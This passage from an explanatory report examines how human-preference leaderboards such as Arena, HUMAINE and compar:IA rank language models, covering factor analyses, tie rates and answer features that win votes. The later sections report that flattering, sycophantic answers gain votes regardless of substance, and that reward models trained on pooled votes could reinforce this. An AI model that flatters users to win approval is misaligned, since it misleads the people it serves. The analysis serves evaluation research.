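Another reason for doubt is that MMLU, a 57-subject exam on which stronger models usually do better, correlates with Arena at −0.12 among the 13 models. Some scores may depend on whether a model replied in the required format, since Maimon and colleagues kept any model that produced valid output for at least half of the trial examples. Votes on actual refusals and admissions of doubt are much better evidence about caution than this factor is.

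### One general ability or several?

Most other studies find that benchmark scores largely rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used principal axis factoring, on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the differences in scores. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

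Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found a single factor, using newer models. Of 421 model configurations on a commercial leaderboard, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, which included tests of paid professional work and of using software tools. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and three different criteria each gave one factor. Zhu then predicted each benchmark from the other eleven. Summarizing those eleven with three factors gave better predictions than using one factor when the prediction method was linear, but not when it used decision trees. One factor can therefore be the right number by the usual criteria and still leave out information that helps predict benchmark scores.

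Several studies find structure of this kind beneath a general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) analysed the scores of 3,792 models on the six benchmarks of an open leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Loadings on a general factor were high, from 0.65 for TruthfulQA to nearly 1 for a set of school science questions. But the single factor fitted the data poorly, with a value of 0.30 on a standard measure of misfit where anything above 0.08 is poor. After accounting for the general factor, scores on common-sense reasoning and TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.56, so models that did better on one than their general strength predicted tended to do worse on the other. In a later version of the leaderboard, scores on the test of following explicit instructions were partly independent of scores on the other tests.

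*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers best, with an average error of 0.21, against 0.23 for a general factor alone. More flexible structures matched the known answers slightly better but had errors of 0.32 or more on unseen ones, which suggests that they had fitted noise.

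Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a wider range of benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the title.

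According to Epoch AI, a dominant factor could reflect either one general ability that improves everything at once or many separate abilities that developers work on simultaneously because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The second component is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

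### Why the count varies

The correlation between two abilities depends heavily on which models are sampled. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models of the same year, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and new models score 4 points higher than old ones on both. In a sample that is half old and half new, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.8. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show inflated correlations for this reason. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the differences on the leading factor, and that adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the common variation by 15 percentage points. Many entries on open leaderboards are also modified copies of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so there are far fewer independent observations than entries.

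The choice of tasks also limits which factors can emerge. Six benchmarks cannot support eight well-defined factors, since each factor needs several tasks with something in common. If only one task tests an ability, the ability ends up in that task's uniqueness. Adding near-copies of the task could turn the same ability into a factor. Maimon and colleagues included nine tasks from a single collection, GLUE, and many tests of reading, so it is unsurprising that language understanding and long documents emerged as separate factors.

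The results also depend on how scores are scaled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and kept five factors. With ordinary scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared differences and rose with model size. Kearns then added model size to the analysis and stretched the scale near its ends, so that moving from 90% to 95% correct counted for more than moving from 50% to 55%. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But stretching the scale without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the new scale seems to explain most of the change.

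Finally, the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them. Kaiser's rule keeps too many when there are few models relative to the number of tasks. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 factors would pass it. Parallel analysis, which Zhu and Kearns used, keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Some of the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues kept might not pass that test. Their varimax rotation also made a general factor unlikely to appear. Zhu chose a rotation that lets factors correlate, because one that keeps them uncorrelated would have spread shared differences across artificially separate factors.

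The dispute matters for Arena because a dominant general factor would explain most of the positive correlations that Maimon and colleagues found. Arena rank correlates at 0.86 with skill at judging the sentiment of film reviews, more than with medical knowledge, although few voters probably choose a chatbot for that skill. Stronger models are better both at that task and at most of what visitors ask for. The evidence that Arena tracks general strength is therefore fairly good. To find out which particular abilities also raise a model's rank, researchers would need to compare many models with similar general strength but different abilities, and include coding among the tasks.

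## How many separate qualities do human raters judge?

Benchmark comparisons can't show which qualities voters noticed in an answer. HUMAINE is a study run by Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants. Participants judge four qualities separately and then name an overall winner. Their answers mostly rise and fall together, but raters do draw some distinctions that a single vote would hide.

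### One conversation with two models

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. The conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. The task took about 15 minutes. Sending both models the same messages keeps the two conversations comparable, though a follow-up question prompted by one model's answer may not fit the other's.

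The participant then chose model A, model B or a tie on each of these qualities:

- **Core task performance and reasoning:** how well the model did the job and how sound its reasoning was.
- **Communication style and presentation:** its language, tone, personality and level of detail.
- **Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness:** how smoothly it handled the conversation and responded to changes of direction.
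- **Trust, ethics and safety:** how reliable, transparent, ethical and safe it seemed.

Raters chose the overall winner last, according to *HUMAINE*, Prolific's post introducing the project. A model's score on each question is its expected total from one comparison with each of its 27 rivals, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Arena's voters are self-selected, whereas Prolific recruited people to fill 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census figures. Prolific also used a language model to detect one-word messages and other signs of low effort. It removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample.

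### How 30 ratings became four

The four qualities came from a pilot study. Prolific asked 514 people in the US to do six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or following up on a job application, each with a different model. They rated each experience on 30 scales, including usefulness, accuracy and cultural awareness.

Four factors passed Kaiser's rule. Petrova and colleagues tried versions with three, four and five factors, and let the factors correlate. The three- and five-factor versions gave some ratings a communality above 1, which is impossible because factors can't explain more than all of the variation in a rating. Such values are a sign that the chosen structure doesn't suit the data. The four-factor version was more stable.

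They also tested a theory with five factors: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide in advance which ratings belong to which factor, then estimate how closely the factors are related. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, slightly above a perfect correlation of 1. Participants who found a model effective also said it reasoned well, so the researchers could not use the ratings to tell the two apart.

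Petrova and colleagues describe their final four qualities as a balance between the statistics and useful conceptual detail, though the statistics alone arguably support fewer. Adaptiveness also overlapped with task effectiveness and reasoning, but it still appeared in a separate question. Trust was more distinct, though still correlated with general performance.

The researchers also report a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.89 for each of the four groups of ratings. Alpha measures how consistently the ratings in a group move together. For k ratings with an average correlation of r, it is

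α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The eight ratings of trust, ethics and safety have an alpha of about 0.92, which is what eight ratings with an average correlation of 0.6 would have. This high alpha supports grouping the eight ratings together. It doesn't show that they differ from the other groups, because any eight of the 30 ratings would also have a high alpha if all 30 measured the same thing.

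The pilot probably overstated how closely the qualities are related, because participants rated one model at a time. A generous person rates everything highly, so all 30 ratings rise together even if that person can tell the qualities apart. Comparing two models removes this problem, because the person is equally generous to both.

### One factor, different rankings

The five answers still share a strong common factor. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data up to June 2026, reports that this factor explains 65% of their variance. If every pair of answers were equally correlated, each correlation would be about 0.56.

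Part of the 65% is inevitable because the overall winner is one of the five answers. If the four qualities were completely unrelated and people based their overall verdict on the plain average of the four, one factor would still explain about 40% of the variance. The 65% is well above that, but closer to it than to the 20% expected for five unrelated answers.

Despite the common factor, models' ranks vary from one quality to another. In Petrova and colleagues' published ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five questions, but xAI's Grok 3 ranked 2nd on task performance and 8th on both communication and fluidity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked 2nd on fluidity, 7th on task performance and 12th on trust. By June 2026, the overall leaders did well on every quality but generally led none. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which ranked 4th overall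 and 1st on fluidity.

The two findings are compatible because the factor describes individual votes, while a ranking averages thousands of them. If 90% of raters gave the same answer about a model on task performance and communication, 7% preferred it only on task performance, and 3% only on communication, the two sets of answers would be highly correlated. Yet the model would win 4 percentage points more often on task performance. With 27 rivals, that difference is worth about one point, which could move the model several places where scores are close.

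Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Models averaged about 1,700 comparisons each, so chance alone could easily move a model's share of wins by 2 percentage points in either direction. Grok 3 narrowly led the trust ranking in Prolific's first release, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led it in the paper, which added one model and about 2,600 comparisons. The shifts for Grok 3 and Magistral are probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the exact ranks are uncertain.

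### Halo effect or general quality?

One explanation for the common factor is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes as an overall evaluation influencing judgements of individual attributes. It credits the original definition to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. For example, a tenant who likes a chatbot's friendly manner might also rate its account of tenancy law as more accurate. Prolific favours this explanation and regards the four ratings as partly redundant versions of one overall preference.

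Another possibility is that the qualities are in fact correlated. The benchmark studies found that stronger models tend to be better at most things. A model that misunderstands a question will also perform the task badly, handle follow-ups poorly and seem unreliable, so an accurate rater would mark it down on all of these.

Medical evaluations show the same difficulty. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of answers to clinical questions from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers on separate criteria. Answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on all the other criteria, including clinical reasoning and handling of uncertainty. In about 5,200 comparisons with full data, the two answers had equal harmlessness scores 42% of the time. When the scores differed, the clinician's preferred answer had the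 higher score 93% of the time. But the same clinician scored the answers and chose the preferred one, so a halo effect could also have produced this agreement.

HUMAINE's raters distinguish between qualities to some extent. Tie rates range from 10% to 65% across questions, and about 17% of decisive votes include at least one quality rating that contradicts the overall winner. Under a pure halo effect, where raters copy one overall impression into every answer, tie rates would be about the same for every question and there would be no contradictions. A halo effect could still influence many of the answers.

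A fairly simple experiment could estimate how much of the link between accuracy and communication ratings comes from the halo effect. Researchers could show several people the same pair of conversations and have each judge only one quality. If the two ratings remained closely related, the link would come from the answers themselves. If the link weakened sharply, much of it would come from the halo effect. HUMAINE's existing data can't be used for this test because its participants judged only their own conversations.

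If models really do differ in one general quality, a single score loses relatively little information. But if a pleasant manner also raises ratings of accuracy, a separate accuracy ranking will still partly measure manner.

### What a tie can mean

Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Communication had a tie rate of 17–20%, depending on the age group, and task performance 32–39%. To allow for these differences, HUMAINE adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

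P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here η is A's advantage over B, and each of the five questions has its own value of ν. For two equal models, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν). A ν of 0.22 gives a tie rate of about 10%, and a ν of 3.7 gives about 65%. The formula can reproduce the frequent ties on the trust question, but it doesn't explain them.

The two models may have been equally trustworthy. Prolific suggests that leading models may have reached a similar standard of safety. This is plausible because the clinicians gave both answers the same harmlessness score in 42% of comparisons, even though they were explicitly judging medical safety.

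The conversation may also have contained no evidence about which model to trust. In an automatic classification, 71.5% of HUMAINE conversations were requests for information, and sports and cooking together made up about 16% of topics. A conversation about cooking rarely tests whether a model will admit a serious mistake or refuse a dangerous request. If this explanation is right, people should distinguish the models more often when the topic makes trust important. Prolific found some support for this. Votes in which trust contradicted the overall verdict were concentrated in health, law, relationships and religion.

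Raters sometimes can't assess the evidence in front of them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians found clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on patients' questions, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the public can rate models similarly even when experts notice differences.

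A rater may also choose a tie because they have no interest in the question or want to finish the form. The question combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety, so someone who found A more transparent and B safer might reasonably choose a tie too. The three-option form records all these cases identically. Separate options for "equally good", "can't tell" and "not relevant" would distinguish at least some of them.

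Ties on Arena are similarly poor evidence that two models are equal. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Across 106,000 votes, the gap between two models' scores had almost no relation to the chance of a tie. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps tied only slightly less often than the rest. Ignoring ties when updating the scores usually improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by a few percent at most.

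Tang and colleagues studied overall votes, but their result is a reason to doubt that the 65% shows the models are equally safe. Prolific has since developed more targeted tests. Its *Leaderboards* lists one with 904 scenarios that put models under pressure on matters such as honesty and safety, and another in which practising clinicians check health advice.

### Why predictions stop at 66%

If raters mainly record one overall judgement, a computer might be able to predict it from the conversation. Prolific tried this using measurements of length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. The best predictors picked the winner in about 66% of decisive votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting the four qualities first and then combining them did no better. A method using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers,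 reached 59%.

Prolific made three further attempts to improve the result:

1. A language model read both conversations and predicted the winner directly. Even with the rater's earlier explanations to help it, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point.
2. A statistical model looked for hidden groups of raters with different preferences. This gave no improvement.
3. A language model saw which answers had won and explained why. Prolific turned its explanations into new features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation, and scored these without revealing the winners. Adding them reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

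The third attempt is a reason to be cautious about explanations of votes. The explanations were convincing when the model had already been given the winner, but they didn't help predict new choices.

Prolific thinks the match between the 66% accuracy and the 65% of variance on the common factor is probably not a coincidence. But the match is weak evidence of a connection, because the two percentages measure different things. Guessing gives 50% accuracy but explains none of the variance. Assuming preferences follow a bell curve, if the common factor explained 65% of the variation in people's overall preferences, someone who knew it exactly would pick the right winner about 80% of the time. Under the same assumption, 66% accuracy corresponds to explaining only about 23% of the variance. Adding or removing a rating question would also change the share on the common factor without changing how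 predictable people's choices are.

The choice of pairs probably lowers the limit too. HUMAINE's method favours matches between models of similar strength, because their results are the most informative for ranking, but these are also the hardest to predict. Prolific found that the measured difference in quality was more than twice as large when there was a clear winner. The same predictors would probably do better on randomly chosen pairs.

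What remains unpredicted could be noise, such as a rater changing their mind for no lasting reason. It could also be a stable preference for something that the predictors missed, such as advice that suited the rater's circumstances. A test–retest study would show the same comparison to the same people twice. Suppose the chance that a person picks their usual favourite is p, the same in every comparison. If the two choices are independent, the chance of picking the same answer both times is

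p² + (1 − p)²

If 55% of choices were the same the second time, p would be about 0.66, and no predictor could do better than the current ones. If 90% were the same, p would be about 0.95, and most of the current predictors' errors would come from stable preferences they can't detect. The second test would need to come late enough for people to forget their first answers, or memory would make their preferences seem more stable than they are. Prolific plans to run such a study.

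### Sweep, focus and flip

Prolific described how people reach a verdict better than it predicted the winner. For each of 48,864 decisive votes, it checked whether, on each of the four qualities, the rater had preferred the overall winner, preferred the other model or called a tie. The resulting patterns fall into three families. After voting, raters also rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use the winner again.

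| Pattern | Share of votes | Ratings of the four qualities | Would use the winner again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | All favour the winner, or one is a tie | 4.52 |
| Focus | About 41% | Some favour the winner and the rest are ties | 4.40 |
| Flip | About 17% | At least one favours the loser | 4.27 |

A sweep could mean that one model was better in every way, or that a strong first impression influenced all of the rater's answers. A sweep can include one tie, so some sweeps are votes where the rater saw no difference in trust. Focus votes depend on fewer qualities, and raters' comments describe the winners as better written or more accurate. Some raters chose the friendlier model even though it had accomplished less.

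The flips are the best evidence that raters can separate the qualities. A person who thinks model A is more trustworthy but still picks model B has made a trade-off that an ordinary Arena vote would not record. Some flips are probably mistakes, but random mistakes wouldn't explain why trust flips cluster in subjects such as health and law. The Bradley–Terry formula weights flips and sweeps equally, although raters are slightly less keen to use the winner again after a flip.

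Raters also tend to repeat their patterns. Among the 9,681 who made at least two comparisons, those who had shown a pattern once showed it again, on average, 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even with other models and topics. Prolific interprets this as partly a personal trait. It could also reflect how people fill in forms, because someone who habitually selects the same model for every question will repeatedly produce sweeps.

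A rater's history helps more in predicting whether they will call a tie than in predicting which model they will choose. Given one tied vote and one decisive vote, a predictor correctly identifies the tie 56% of the time without that history and 65–70% of the time with it. People seem to agree more about which answer is better than about whether the difference is large enough to matter.

For the pairs of models that met most often, a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points from one rating pattern to another. Explaining disagreement by these patterns is partly circular, because Prolific works out the pattern from the same ratings as the vote. A model with an attractive style will do well among votes that style decided. The pattern describes a vote after it happens, so it can't replace information about the voter collected beforehand.

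### Age changes rankings but says little about one voter

Petrova and colleagues found that age affected rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 but 5th among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked 2nd in the younger group and 10th in the older one. Older people also declared a tie for overall winner slightly more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

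But Prolific later reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. Its evidence is about how people rate, not which model they prefer. Demographic groups differ by only about a percentage point in how often they show each rating pattern, and they predict about 1% of the variation in how much people write in their comments. The common factor also looks almost the same in every group, with loadings that differ by less than 0.04.

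Even if the 1% applied to the choice of model, it wouldn't contradict the changes in rank. Suppose younger people choose a certain model 55% of the time and older people 45% of the time, with equal numbers in each group. Each group is 5 points from the average of 50%, so the variance due to age is 0.05², or 0.0025. The total variance of an evenly split yes-or-no choice is 0.25, so age explains 1% of it. Knowing a person's age would raise the accuracy of predicting their choice from 50% to 55%.

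The same 10-point gap is large in a ranking. If it applied against all 27 rivals, the model would score 2.7 points more among younger people than among older people, enough to move it several places where scores are close. Some of the reported changes in rank are still likely to be noise, because each group supplied only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons. Prolific also concluded in its original post that differences between groups were too small to change the top of the ranking fundamentally.

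Country has a similar effect in the June 2026 data. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. A company choosing a chatbot for British customers could reasonably use the British ranking, but would learn very little about what any one customer will prefer.

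## Which features of an answer win votes?

Voters on most platforms don't record why they preferred an answer. Researchers can instead measure features of the answers, such as the number of words and headings, and test which ones predict the votes. These studies consistently find that substance matters and that structured formatting tends to win extra votes. Their findings on length conflict, and they can't show whether formatting misleads voters or helps them.

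### Adding style to the formula

A long answer from a strong model may win because it is long or because the model is strong. To separate the two, the Arena team added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls the method style control:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. A computer estimates all the strengths and weights together, by reducing the same penalty as in the basic formula. It can tell them apart because a model's answers vary from prompt to prompt. If a model does better against the same opponents when its answer is the longer one, length gets the credit. If it does equally well either way, the credit goes to the model's strength.

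LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, headings, list items and bold phrases. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A 20-token difference therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale to make their weights comparable.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. This means that a difference of one standard deviation in length multiplies the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by e^0.249, or about 1.28. Between equally strong models, the answer that was longer by this amount would win 56% of the time, equivalent to an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists was 0.111.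 Long answers contain more lists, so most of this apparent preference for lists could equally be a preference for length.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

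The extra terms can also describe things other than style. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into blind comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias.

An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so removing the effect of position is easy to justify. Removing the effect of length is harder to justify because, as LMSYS acknowledges, showing the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then also remove some of the effect of quality from the rankings.

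### Pooled and within-model effects

A feature can appear to win votes merely because strong models use it more. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time, whether or not it flatters the user, and gives the more flattering answer in 80% of their contests. The more flattering answer then wins

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62

of the votes. Its odds of winning are 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6 to 1, although flattery has no effect at all. This is a pooled effect, the feature's link with winning across all votes. The within-model effect is the link that remains once the formula includes each model's strength. Here it is an odds ratio of 1, meaning no link.

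The distortion can also go the other way and make flattery seem to lose votes. If the weak model gave the more flattering answer in 80% of contests, flattering answers would win only 38% of the time.

Controlling for a model's overall strength removes stable differences between models, but not differences among one model's answers. For example, a model may write more headings when it knows a subject well. Headings would then predict wins even if voters cared only about the content.

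### Formatting and vocabulary on compar:IA

The most detailed study of this kind, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 votes on French conversations from compar:IA, the French government's platform. It left out ties, and its main analyses cover 116 models with at least 100 votes each. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text on the screen when the person voted.

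The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after adjusting for the models' strengths.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
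| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. The estimates shrink from left to right because the features usually appear together. An answer with headings tends to be long and contain lists and bold text, so the votes can't show exactly how much each feature contributes. Bold text keeps the largest share throughout.

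Varied vocabulary had an even larger effect than bold text, at +16.8%. The researchers measured variety by calculating the share of distinct words in every run of 50 consecutive words and averaging the results. If a typical run contains 40 different words, the score is 0.8. Unlike a count over the whole answer, this score hardly depends on length. The effect was still between 11% and 14% when they used another measure of variety, or excluded common words or capitalised words. It may still reflect specific, technical content rather than good writing. Readability had almost no effect, and a high share of long sentences had a small negative effect.

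Much of the pooled pattern came from differences between models. Adding the models' strengths to the formula lowered the figure for bold text from +29.1% to +11.0%, for varied vocabulary from +32.3% to +16.8%, and for average sentence length from +23.7% to +2.3%. Models that win often on compar:IA write longer sentences, but the longer sentences seem to add little to their chances of winning.

The effect of formatting also depends on the length of the conversation and the task. In the formatting-only analysis, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one message, but by only 7.4% when they voted after several. The effect of varied vocabulary barely changed. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text may help people who have little else to go on. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways. A rough sorting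 by task suggests that code blocks help in programming answers (+13.1%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%), which would explain why they seem to have little effect overall.

### Do adjusted ranks track ability better?

Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live compar:IA leaderboard adjusts only for length and formatting. In July 2026, that adjustment put GPT-5.3 1st instead of 47th and Mistral Medium 28th instead of 2nd.

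The adjusted order would seem more believable to many people, which is only weak evidence for it because their expectations come partly from other rankings. Zilinskas and colleagues instead compared the ranks with benchmarks that involve no voting. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, the raw ranks correlated with the index at 0.72. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.64. On GPQA, the graduate science questions, the three correlations were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.66.

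Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The seven results are not independent because they share many of the same models. They don't prove that the adjustment makes the ranking worse, but they don't suggest that it brings the ranking closer to ability either. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest, had no matching score on the Epoch index, so the main comparison couldn't test their new positions.

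One explanation is that more capable models also format more. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headings correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating. If good organisation is part of a good answer, removing its effect from the rating also removes some of the quality being measured. But the rating comes from the same votes, so the correlation would look similar if formatting won votes without making answers better. Showing voters the same text with and without formatting could settle the matter.

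Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard because they can miss the value of presentation. An examiner marking a science question ignores headings, but headings may help a tenant find one fact in a long answer. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on presentation.

### Substance and flattery in HUMAINE

Counting an answer's headings does not measure its quality. For HUMAINE, Prolific had language models score the conversations on 14 features, including "substance", its term for how far the answer achieved the user's goal. The table covers 49,383 decisive votes on 51 models. An odds ratio above 1 means the answer with more of the feature tended to win.

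| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Calibration (confidence that fits the evidence) | not given | 0.91 |

If two models were equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation more substance would win 56% of votes. The figure would be 53% for sycophancy and 48% for calibration. Engagement (1.31) and attention to the user's own situation (1.21) had within-model effects about as large as that of substance, and both effects remained clearly positive after Prolific adjusted for substance.

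Sycophancy had almost no correlation with substance (0.04), and its effect on votes did not change when Prolific adjusted for substance. People therefore seem to reward praise and agreement whether or not the answer is good.

The sycophancy effect shrinks by about 60% on the formula's logarithmic scale once the formula includes model strength (from ln 1.33, or 0.285, to ln 1.12, or 0.113). Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but flattery by weak models would make the pooled effect too small, as in the example of the strong and weak models. For the effect to shrink, the models that flatter more must, on average, also win more for other reasons. Reasoning models may partly explain this. Prolific found that they tend to flatter less than their opponents and rank in the bottom half because people find them careful but clinical. The link between flattery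 and strength can't hold for every model, since Prolific also reports that the models relying most on flattery are near the bottom.

The distinction matters for training because a reward model scores answers without information about which model wrote them. Prolific warns that training on pooled votes would therefore reward sycophancy at more than twice its true value. That is probably the worst case, since a good reward model can detect much of a strong model's quality from the text.

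Prolific also compared two types of win. In the first, the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering. In the second, the less effective answer won while being wordier or more flattering. The first type was 2.49 times as common (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60). This is good evidence against the view that flattery and padding decide most votes, but many votes fit neither type. The two types' shares of the vote differed by about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 and 6 in 2026. With a ratio of about 2.5, that means the two types together make up less than a quarter of votes.

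When Prolific rebuilt its ranking without the effects of sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, but a few models moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Chat each rose three places. The high correlation is unsurprising because the effects are small. A model whose answers were half a standard deviation more flattering than its rivals' would gain only about 10 points on Arena's scale. But comparing the two rankings can't detect flattery that all models share. Prolific's adjustment also left out formatting. On compar:IA, where the full adjustment included formatting and vocabulary, the correlation between the raw and adjusted ranks was lower, at 0.915.

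### When language models score the features

Prolific's figures depend on how accurately language models score answers for substance and sycophancy. Random scoring errors usually pull an odds ratio towards 1, so the real effects could be larger than those in the table, but the effect of systematic errors is harder to predict.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six language-model judges with human voters on up to 5,000 Arena prompts. All six gave less weight than the voters did to length, creativity and engagement, and more weight to bold text. These were judgements of which answer was better overall, not scores for separate features. If Prolific's scoring models weigh these features in a similar way, however, they judge substance somewhat differently from the people who voted.

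Scoring answers with several models is a partial check on the scores. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to score answers to 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from Arena on 12 qualities. The researchers also scored a sample by hand. They trained a program to predict the votes from these scores and calculated how much each quality contributed to its predictions. Correctness and plausibility were among the five most influential qualities for every set of scores, and completeness was among them for all but one.

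This finding supports the view that voters reward substance, at least where answers are definitely right or wrong. But Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right, regardless of truth. Correct answers usually sound right too, so the finding doesn't show how voters treat wrong answers that sound right.

### The same trait in different datasets

Arena and HUMAINE each have their own voters and prompts. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared three collections of votes: 10,000 English conversations from Arena in mid-2024; MultiPref, in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs; and PRISM, about 8,000 conversations on controversial or value-laden subjects. For each pair, a Gemini model decided which answer showed more of a trait, such as confidence or politeness. The researchers then calculated the trait's strength:

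strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the voter picked the answer with more of the trait. If one answer is clearly wordier in 80% of pairs, and voters choose the wordier answer in 60% of those, the strength is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.8, or 0.16.

That is the actual strength of verbosity in the Arena data. Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11, and confident statements and examples 0.10 each. Conciseness scored −0.09. Because the strength formula multiplies by relevance, a trait that voters strongly dislike can still score near zero if it is rare, as refusals do. The figures are pooled across models, so they reflect any tendency of strong models to write long, well-formatted answers.

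In MultiPref, experts shared these preferences but held them less strongly than non-experts did. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert votes, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's votes. PRISM's participants also preferred verbose, confident and factually correct answers, but they favored more polite and less casual language than Arena's voters did.

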